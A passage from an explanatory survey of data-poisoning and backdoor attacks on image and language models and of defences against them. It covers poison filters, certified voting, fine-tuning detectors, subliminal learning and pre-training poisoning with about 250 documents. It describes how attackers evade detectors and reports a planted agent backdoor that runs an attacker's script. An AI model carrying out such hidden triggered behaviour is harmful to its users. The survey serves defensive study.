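- how closely its image resembles the images of similar texts;
- whether going from the example to similar images and then to similar texts leads to the same examples as going in the opposite order;
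- how much less alike the example and its neighbours are in one medium than in the other;
- how common its most frequent phrase is in the whole collection;
- how much better its text matches those of similar images after the removal of one phrase.

A picture of a dog with a caption about a cat would get suspicious values on several of these scores. The filter combines the scores into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It then looks for a group of examples with much higher counts than the rest, and adjusts the group if many members share an uncommon phrase or if the scores drop sharply after the first few. The filter uses the size of the group to decide how much to remove, so the defender does not need to know ε.

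Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. After retraining, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. The next best filter caught 46.9% of the poison and removed 23% of the clean data. The nearest-neighbour filter by Huang and colleagues caught only 7.4% of the poison, although it had been almost perfect in its inventors' tests, so results in this area seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

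Catching most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisoned examples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate went from 93% to 94%. In a separate run, removing every poisoned example reduced the success rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the backdoor.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked and adjusted the images, the wording or both. The results partly support the idea that an attack can't avoid detection without becoming weaker. Changing both in an attack called BadCLIP++ cut the filter's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. In a text-guided attack, however, alternating between two wordings cut recall from 100% to 12.7% without weakening the attack. After filtering, that attack succeeded 16.5% of the time,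 up from 1.6%, though the results varied widely between training runs.

The filter is also sensitive to conditions that the defender cannot check. In the main comparison, it caught every BadCLIP++ example at a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. On resampled data, it caught none at any of the four rates tested below 5%, while still discarding a tenth of the collection. Replacing one ready-made image network with another cut its recall for the same attack from 100% to 1%. On collections with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples, and 20% when the collection mixed several sources. Unusual relationships between images and texts are common in clean data too, as one would expect from the indistinguishability argument.

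### Backdoors hidden by the trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, but the attacker in the proof trains the model and does not need to tamper with the data. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could deliver an accurate classifier, then charge applicants to learn a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

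One method of planting a backdoor works for any classifier. The company training the model adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the classifier's answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. Without the key, no feasible computation can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, although an expert who reads the model's code might notice the extra component.

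Another construction remains hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and fixed and only the last layer is trained. The company draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret direction but passes every efficient test of randomness. In one version, adding the secret direction to an input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the network's decision. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems, including some used in cryptography, are hard to solve.

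In this attack, the company can follow the agreed training procedure on clean data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a data filter would have nothing to remove. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or demand proof that the company generated them honestly.

The theorem therefore does not show that poisoned data are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues even suggest that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, because of spectral filters like the one by Tran and colleagues. The attacks by Qi and colleagues evaded those filters, so the suggestion was too optimistic about them, but evading known filters is a much weaker result than provably evading all filters.

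### Limiting influence without finding the poison

A defender can also leave the poison in the data and limit how much a few examples can affect the predictions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one network on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

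Suppose 50 networks, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a picture, with 34 for "frog" and 14 for "cat". Each added poisoned example can turn at most one frog vote into a cat vote, which narrows the gap of 20 by two. The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay "frog" after nine added examples, and after a tenth if ties go to "frog". An altered example counts twice, because it disappears from one part and may appear in another. The guarantee requires no assumption about how clean data look and holds for deep networks, but training must be exactly repeatable.

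The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each network trains on only a small share of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of training examples an attacker can add or remove while the vote provably still classifies at least half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy without poison (%) | Examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 |
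| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 44.5 | none |

Digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen images, so the vote stays accurate and withstands poison amounting to almost 1% of the data. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on all the images reach about 92% accuracy, and the defender loses more than 20 percentage points of that to protect against nine poisoned examples out of 50,000. The backdoor attacks described earlier mostly used between 64 and 5,000 poisoned examples.

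The vote limits the influence of any small group of records, so the defender does not have to tell poison from natural features. If a defender divided the warfarin records into 50 parts and trained a model on each, the 17 patients with rare gene variants would affect at most 17 models, and the other 33 could outvote anything learned from those patients. A small group of poisoned records would have equally little influence.

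*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger would not have worked without the poison. The guarantee is that the vote on a triggered picture stays what it would have been with clean training data. If a tennis ball in the picture already causes networks trained on clean data to misclassify it, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer.

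*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reduces this drawback somewhat by training several networks on each example, in a fixed pattern, which improves the guarantee. But there may be little room for better voting schemes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence for large datasets, provided the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

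Levine and Feizi show how much learning from unlabelled images can help when the attacker can change only labels. All the networks can then share features learned from the full set of images, and each network uses its own part of the data only for the labels. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89%, and the vote withstood 392 changed training labels for at least half of the test images. However, this variant offers no guarantee against triggers, because it assumes that the images have not been altered.

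## Screening fine-tuning data for language models

Partition voting requires training dozens of separate networks, which is rarely practical for a language model with billions of parameters. Screening the data takes less compute, at least for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished language model further on a smaller dataset. The dataset often consists of a few thousand instruction-response pairs, some of them from users or other outsiders. With so few examples, a defender can run a fairly compute-heavy test on each one, which isn't practical for the billions of documents used in pre-training.

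Most filters for image classifiers, such as spectral signatures, first group the examples by label. Translations and summaries have no such labels, and nearly every response is different. A request also has many acceptable answers, so a response to which a model assigns low probability may be a good answer in unusual words. Poisoned responses can also be fluent and on topic. In one attack described below, the poisoned translations are correct but end with an extra sentence. In another, the poisoned responses are ordinary mathematics questions.

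### High loss in instruction tuning

An early test of filtering fine-tuning data used each example's loss. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on about 5,000 examples from ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They added 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and labelled them as positive. A model with 3 billion parameters then misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond in 13 tasks it had not seen in training.

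To find the poison, a model was trained for two passes through the data and the examples were ranked by loss. Removing half of the poison meant discarding the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss, about 315 examples, of which only 50 were poisoned. After retraining, the model still misclassified 35.2% of the James Bond texts, and its accuracy on ordinary validation data was 3.0% lower.

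The result depended heavily on when the loss was measured. Before any fine-tuning, removing half of the poison would have meant discarding 22.4% of the data. After six passes over the data, the figure was 53.2%, slightly worse than discarding examples at random, because the model had by then memorized the poison.

Stopping training after two passes over the data worked better against this attack than filtering. It reduced the misclassification rate to 21.4% but lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. The model learned the poison later than the clean examples, as expected from the earlier image experiments with sparse backdoors.

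Ranking examples by loss worked less well in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026), which used a similar attack on a smaller model and poisoned about 1,000 of 50,000 examples. None of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss was poisoned, although a random 1,000 would have included about 20. Li trained the model for ten passes over the data, so it may already have memorized the poisoned examples.

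### Repeated wording in the responses

Newer detectors use other signals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, look for wording that many suspicious responses share. In their attacks, a trigger in the input makes the model add a fixed sentence to an otherwise normal response, for example "Get out of my way!" at the end of a translation. Their method, RFTC, has four steps:

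1. Give each input to a small reference model that was trained on other data for the same task.
2. Split the recorded response into sentences, and measure what share of each sentence's word pairs also occurs in the reference model's answer. If the share is below 10% for any sentence, treat the example as suspicious.
3. Represent each suspicious response by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other responses, and sort the responses into clusters.
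4. Keep the cluster whose members are most spread out, and remove all the others.

The second step examines sentences separately because one added sentence barely changes the score of a long response. On its own, this step flagged 11% to 15% of the clean examples, since a good translation can differ a lot from the reference. Clustering then separates most of these from the poisoned responses, which form tight groups because they share a sentence, while the clean ones have little in common. A nearest-neighbour filter would classify the tightly grouped poison as normal, as it did in the spam experiments, whereas RFTC uses the tight grouping as evidence of an attack.

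Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, with Llama-2-7B as the model to protect. They poisoned 1% to 5% of the data, using rare words, pairs of interjections or a particular sentence structure as triggers. In the main tests, RFTC caught 96% to 100% of the poison and removed almost no clean examples. Filtering reduced the attacks' success rate from 80%–99% to zero.

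An older method, ONION, looks for words that make a sentence less predictable to a language model. It caught all the rare-word poison in the two full translation datasets but also flagged 77% and 85% of the clean examples.

RFTC was less reliable in some other tests. In a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% rare-word poison, it caught only 65% of the poisoned examples. On clean data, it removed 0.04% of one translation dataset, 4.7% of the other, and 9.4% of the question-answering dataset. When it finds more than one cluster, it discards all but one, even if every cluster is clean. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference step is difficult for open-ended tasks. A small model can produce a rough translation for comparison, but two good essays on the same subject may share few word pairs.

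### The spread of a single gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *GradSentry*. Their filter scores each example separately, from the change that it would make to the model's output layer. This layer converts the internal representation at each position in the text into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights is

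G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ.

Here pₜ contains the probabilities that the model gives to all possible tokens at position t, eₜ is 1 for the token that actually occurs and 0 for the rest, and hₜ is the representation. The filter then works as follows:

1. Compute G with the model that is about to be fine-tuned, and keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in each of its main directions.
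3. Divide each value by their sum to get shares q₁ to q₁₆, and compute the normalized entropy, −Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ / ln 16.
4. Plot the distribution of the scores over the dataset, and put the threshold in the valley between the low and high peaks. If there is no clear valley, use 0.7.
5. Remove every example above the threshold.

The score is 0 if the gradient has only one direction, 0.25 if it is split equally between two, and 1 if it is split equally among all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that clean examples mainly reinforce a few directions the model already uses. A poisoned example has to train the model on both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the malicious output, so its gradient spreads over more directions.

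Response length may also be part of the reason. Each position adds a rank-one matrix, so if the loss counts only response tokens, as is common, a two-token response has at most two nonzero singular values and cannot score above 0.25. Every attack in the study added the same phrase, telling the user to click on a malicious link for more information. That phrase is much longer than a typical answer to a factual question. A test with long clean answers would help separate the two explanations.

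The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned. GradSentry detected all the poisoned examples in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate, which had ranged from 50% to 99.5%, fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It was above 97% on three datasets but only 70% to 73% on the fourth, WebQA.

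With a recall of 100%, an F1 score of 73% corresponds to a precision of about 58%, so roughly four in ten flagged examples were clean. WebQA has 3,401 training examples, 340 of them poisoned, so the filter must have removed about 250 clean ones as well. On unpoisoned versions of the datasets, it removed less than 1% of the examples from three of them but 10.6% from WebQA.

GradSentry scores each example without comparing it to the others, so it does not need most of the data to be clean. It caught all the poison even at a poisoning rate of 90%. Precision was lower when poison was rare, and the F1 score averaged 82% at rates of 5% or less. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model of this size.

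How well clustering methods work depends more on the set-up. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients, caught at least 88% of the poison in every main test by Zhao and colleagues. In the translation tests by Chen and colleagues, which used less poison, it sometimes caught as little as 34%.

### Influence on reversed inputs

Li's detector estimates each training example's influence, meaning how much the model's loss on a test input would change if the example were removed. Reversing the meaning of the test input, such as by putting "Not:" in front of a review, should reverse the sign of a clean training example's influence. A poisoned example trains the model to respond to the trigger regardless of the rest of the text, so its influence should stay strong and keep its sign.

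The full method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the suspect data and estimate the influence of every training example on a set of test inputs.
2. Repeat the calculation after each of six changes to the test inputs, including negations, antonyms, paraphrases and reordered clauses.
3. Flag either the examples whose influence varies most across the changes, or those that look suspicious under several kinds of change.

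The first rule in step 3 does not fit the original reasoning well. If the influence of poison stays the same when the text changes, its variance should be low, not high. Li explains that different changes interact differently with the trigger, but this is a separate hypothesis. Paraphrasing and reordering preserve meaning, so they should not reverse the influence of clean examples either.

The best results come from a small test that used T5-small, a model far smaller than Llama-2-7B, and 1,000 film-review sentences, about 33 of them poisoned. A single change gave a precision of 3.5%, hardly better than the 3.3% expected from random flagging. With all six changes, the variance rule caught all the poison at a precision of 66%, and the voting rule caught 91% without flagging any clean examples. However, Li reports an accuracy of 95.0% for the voting rule. Catching 91% of the poison with no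 false positives implies 99.7%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The method did worse on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, for which the full procedure required too much memory. A simple threshold on influence caught all the poisoned examples, but its precision was 5.9% at a poisoning rate of 5%, so it flagged about 85% of the data.

Another test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1% poison. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 stopped the attack completely, although most of the poison probably stayed in the data, since GSM8K has around 7,500 training problems. The detector may have found the poisoned examples that mattered most to the attack.

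The table compares the main results. RFTC's precision is approximate because Chen and colleagues report the share of clean data removed, which rounded to zero.

| Detector | Signal | Model | Poisoning rate (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFTC | Shared wording in responses | Llama-2-7B | 1–5 | 96–100 | about 100 |
| GradSentry | Gradient spread over many directions | Llama-2-7B | 10 | 100 | 54–100 |
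| Influence, variance rule | Influence varies as inputs change | T5-small | 3.3 | 100 | 66 |
| Influence, voting rule | Suspicious under several kinds of change | T5-small | 3.3 | 91 | 100 |

GradSentry is also faster than Li's calculation, which took up to four hours for 1,000 examples on one graphics processor, or about 14 seconds each. GradSentry takes a small fraction of a second per example on a much larger model.

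### Poison without a fixed phrase

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) seems to conflict with these results, since it reports that filtering was mostly useless. It studies a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers contributed by many users. One contributor submits poisoned examples to make the finished model reveal other people's questions. Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question on some topic with an ordinary question on that topic, which teaches the model to produce training questions on request. With 100 such examples among 5,040 clean ones, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could extract almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4% for one model.

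Furukawa and Oprea tried three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses and on both together, with thresholds that flagged 2% of the texts. They also used a language model to classify each instruction-response pair as suitable or unsuitable for training. Five of the ten tests found no poison. One of the anomaly detectors did best when applied to the responses, catching 39% of the poison at a precision of 37%, for an F1 score of 0.378. The language model caught 4%, and its precision of 1.7% was slightly worse than that of random flagging.

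The outcomes probably differ mainly because of what the poisoned examples have in common. In the tests of RFTC and GradSentry, all poisoned examples of one type ended in the same malicious text. In Li's tests, they contained the same name and had the same label or answer. RFTC looks for such repetition directly, and GradSentry and Li's method probably benefit from it. TraceGuard, the filter for image-text pairs, also relies on patterns that poisoned examples share. But the responses in the crowdsourcing attack are all different, and each is a sensible question a real user might have submitted, so a detector that looks for strange text has little to find, and a judge that reads one pair at a time sees nothing harmful.

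However, the attacker used only five different instructions, one for each topic, and repeated each in about 20 examples. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors, which would have reduced the 100 poisoned instructions to five. (One detector had a recall of 40% on the instructions, which probably means it caught two of those five.) Counting repeated instructions might have exposed this version of the attack, although an attacker could vary the wording.

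The comparison is also indirect, because nobody has run both sets of detectors on the same poison. RFTC would probably leave the crowdsourcing poison in the data, because the poisoned responses are about as varied as the clean ones. GradSentry's result is harder to predict.

### Attackers who know the detector

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to make the gradients of poisoned examples look more like those of clean ones. This attacker added neutral sentences to the input and put part of the correct answer before the malicious phrase. In eight tests with 10% poison, GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. Without the filter, seven of the eight attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the changes had not weakened the poison much.

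This attacker kept the same malicious phrase, which is probably what makes the poison detectable. Zhao and colleagues point out that a stronger attacker could choose examples to lower the entropy score while preserving the backdoor. They did not test such an attack, and they claim robustness only against the attacks they tried.

*Localize-and-Detect*, by Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), includes a test in which evasion did weaken the attack. Their method examines the fine-tuned model instead of the data. It targets poison that needs no trigger phrase in the input and makes a model insert certain content, such as the word "Guatemala", whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing verse. In their tests, a published scanner that searches models for trigger phrases flagged none of the 18 models poisoned this way.

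The audit needs access to both the fine-tuned model and the original model. It compares their next-token probabilities on 141 tasks and selects the three tasks with the largest differences. For each of these, it samples 90 responses from both models and reports an attack if any word or short phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original model's.

Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with 10, 30 or 50 examples added to 1,000 clean ones. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning at least 60% of responses on the target task contained the planted content. The audit identified the correct task for 45 of the 53 and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. It depends on having the target task on its list. When they removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

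An attacker can try to evade the audit by expressing the content in several ways, so that no single word appears in most responses. Sun and colleagues trained 12 models with such attacks, using alternatives that shared no words. All 12 attacks were less successful than the originals. Only two still reached the 60% mark, and the audit detected both. This supports the idea that poison must be repetitive to be effective, but 12 models are a small sample, and the planted content was always a name.

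Avoiding a detector often makes an attack weaker, but not always. An earlier attack that rotated among five aliases stayed above 60% in total and evaded detection because no single alias was common enough to detect. The audit also missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verse, because the original model already used that word.

### Subliminal learning

A detector that looks for repeated content works only if that content appears in the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case where it is absent, which they call subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the experiment, a teacher language model is told to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then generates unrelated text, such as continuations of number sequences. A student model trains only on this text. The student sometimes acquires the trait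 and, when asked about its favourite animal, gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues kept only the sequences in the required number format, and the trait still passed to the student. This happened reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers later reproduced it with Gemma-3-4B. However, the teacher and student generally had to start from the same or closely related base models. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about cats that any model could learn, because a student with a different base model should then have learned it too.

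A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has the base model's parameters, and the teacher's parameters differ from these by a small vector d. For one training example, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

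dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. No example moves the student away from the teacher, whatever it is about, and most move it slightly closer. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. If the student starts from a different model, its J has no particular relation to d, and the argument fails. The calculation also does not strictly cover a teacher that has only received an instruction, because its parameters are the same as the base model's.

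Scoring examples one by one is poorly suited to this kind of data. In the simplified calculation, every example shifts the model slightly in a similar direction, and none has to be unusual. Ordinary-looking points can shift a linear regression in the same way. A filter that removes the highest-scoring 10% would leave most of the total effect in place, unless a few examples accounted for most of it. The whole dataset may consist of ordinary-looking examples that shift the model the same way, so there may be no clean majority to compare them with.

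How much this matters in practice is still unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is correct, the risk depends on the training method as well as the data. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

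If another language model generated the training data, the developer can also avoid the condition that Cloud and colleagues identified by fine-tuning a model from an unrelated family. This depends on the supplier being honest about where the data came from.

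## Pre-training data: few poisoned documents among billions

A developer can test every example in a small fine-tuning dataset and often knows who supplied it. Pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from general text, can use billions of documents, mostly web pages written by strangers. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling a percentage of the data. Larger datasets therefore seemed safer, because an attacker would have to write more text. For example, controlling 0.1% of a trillion tokens would take a billion tokens.

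### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, except for some of the smaller ones, which trained on half or twice that, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

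The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, so the researchers counted the attack as a success if the perplexity of the model's output was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The backdoor was just as strong in the largest model, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The result also fits Manoj and Blum's theory,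 in which the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones.

Two smaller experiments gave similar results. One continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned data that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The other fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

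Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments that used poisoned examples to teach models to answer in German when the user name was Michael. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model never answered in German after training on the poisoned examples alone, but did so 98.7% of the time when the training data also included many clean examples. A defender who tests suspicious examples by training on them alone could therefore miss the backdoor.

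The figure of 250 comes from a narrow test. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

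### What survives later training

Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on good answers, then train it on comparisons between better and worse answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned with one of four attacks. They then put the models through both later stages using only clean data.

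Three attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards: producing gibberish, repeating a confidential prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack clearly persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000. This is compatible with the results of Souly and colleagues, in which 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough and about 168,000 were not.

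In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to act as agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script controlled by the attacker. Most of the poisoned documents that worked were ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. Documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations were much less effective.

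One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can appear in a user's own request. The table shows the results for the prose documents after all later training. An attack counts as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command.

| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens (%) | Prompts with a success (%) |
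|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | File path | about 500,000 | 0.1 | 92.7 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | about 500,000 | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025 | 20.8 |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 250 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the others are single runs. Results varied between runs (from 3.8% to 20.0% in the second row), so the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% means little. But 250 documents produced no successes in any of the five combinations of model and trigger that Hu and colleagues tried. The number an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour and on the training that follows, even if it depends little on the amount of clean data.

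The effect of model size is also unclear. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite after clean fine-tuning, for an attack that made models favour one company over a competitor. Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens shifted preferences by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After clean fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion).

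### When the poisoning rate is close to zero

The guarantees for the filters described earlier limit the damage in terms of the poisoning rate. The covariance filter's error is of order σ√ε, and TRIM's is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean optimum. Poison made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model by Souly and colleagues. At that rate, √ε is about 0.0013 and 1/(1 − α) is 1.0000016, so both guarantees would allow almost no damage.

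Such guarantees can hold while a backdoor works perfectly, because a backdoor barely changes average performance on clean data. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean model scored 58.3%.

The poisoning rate ε is still a useful measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pre-training data and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately proportional to a power of ε, so it shrinks towards zero as the poison becomes rarer. Their proof for smooth losses predicts that the damage grows with ε², because small parameter changes near the optimum barely affect the loss. The measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, which they attribute to rare examples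 that carry much of the signal. A filter that reduces ε will limit general damage, but it can leave enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor.

When ε is this small, there is no natural choice for the share of data a filter should trim. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, removing the top 5% discards 50 million documents, or 200,000 for every poisoned one. Removing only 375, or 1.5 times the number of poisoned documents, would work only if the ranking were almost perfect. iTrim's method of choosing the share would not help either, because removing 250 documents from a billion causes no visible bend in the training loss.

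Variance is also a poor signal at this scale. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the proof for spectral signatures requires the poisoned and clean averages to be about 4,900 standard deviations apart, compared with about 8 for the 500 poisoned images discussed earlier. Dividing the data into smaller groups would lower the requirement, but web pages have no class labels to divide them by.

### A worked example with a billion documents

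Suppose a filter examines a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and flags 99% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. It then flags 247 or 248 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at one minute each, would take about 83 years of full-time work.

The developer could discard everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of the documents is minor by the standards of pre-training. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a single quality filter that cut a collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion, about 32%. The 1% could still matter if it contained most of the text on some rare subject. Otherwise, low precision is acceptable, and the filter's value depends mainly on its recall.

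If N poisoned documents must remain for an attack to work, and the filter has recall r, the attacker needs to get about N/(1 − r) documents as far as the filter. For N = 250, that means:

| Recall (%) | Documents the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 |
| 50 | 500 |
| 90 | 2,500 |
| 99 | 25,000 |
| 99.9 | 250,000 |

With these numbers, 250 documents survive on average. At 99% recall, an attacker needs about 27,700 poisoned documents for a 95% chance that at least 250 survive.

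The recall a filter needs depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker can place. Hu and colleagues argue that it must be near-perfect because attacks require so little poison, but a recall of 60% would cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, which was too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The strongest attacks by Hu and colleagues used 500,000 documents, and reducing those to 2,500 takes a recall of 99.5%.

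The calculation assumes that 250 is the right threshold, although it was too low for the agent backdoor and may be too high for other behaviours. It also assumes that the filter catches each poisoned document independently, but the filter may catch all or none of the documents written to the same pattern.

Most importantly, it assumes that recall stays the same when the attacker knows the filter. A recall of 99% in tests could mean that a filter catches every document from 99 known attacks and none from the hundredth. An attacker who finds that hundredth attack needs only 250 documents. Many of the tools developers use to filter pre-training data are public, so an attacker can test documents against them before publishing anything.

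### What ordinary data cleaning removes

Developers already discard most of what their crawlers collect, which removes some of the poison. Graf and colleagues estimated how much it removes when an attacker posts comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of web pages, then processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3, a public training dataset.

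Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker seeking 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. They consider this feasible with automated commenting.

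The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so they hardly distinguished the two. Adding a filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined text and code that activists had put online. They collected output from Poison Fountain, the project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI crawlers. Human reviewers found errors such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5% of its code samples. A public cleaning procedure for code accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. The procedure barely reduced the share of samples with errors, which was 65.2% among those it accepted.

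One filtering procedure accepted 50.8% of Poison Fountain's documents, another 13.0% and a third 0.1%. Most rejections came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and that rule rejected real technical documentation even more often. A model trained to recognize high-quality text rated 42.6% of the poisoned documents as good enough to keep, but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

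These tests concern faulty content, and nobody has shown that Poison Fountain plants a backdoor. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested poison from three published attacks that do change models. The acceptance rates for this poison were all within 6.4 percentage points of those for matching clean examples.

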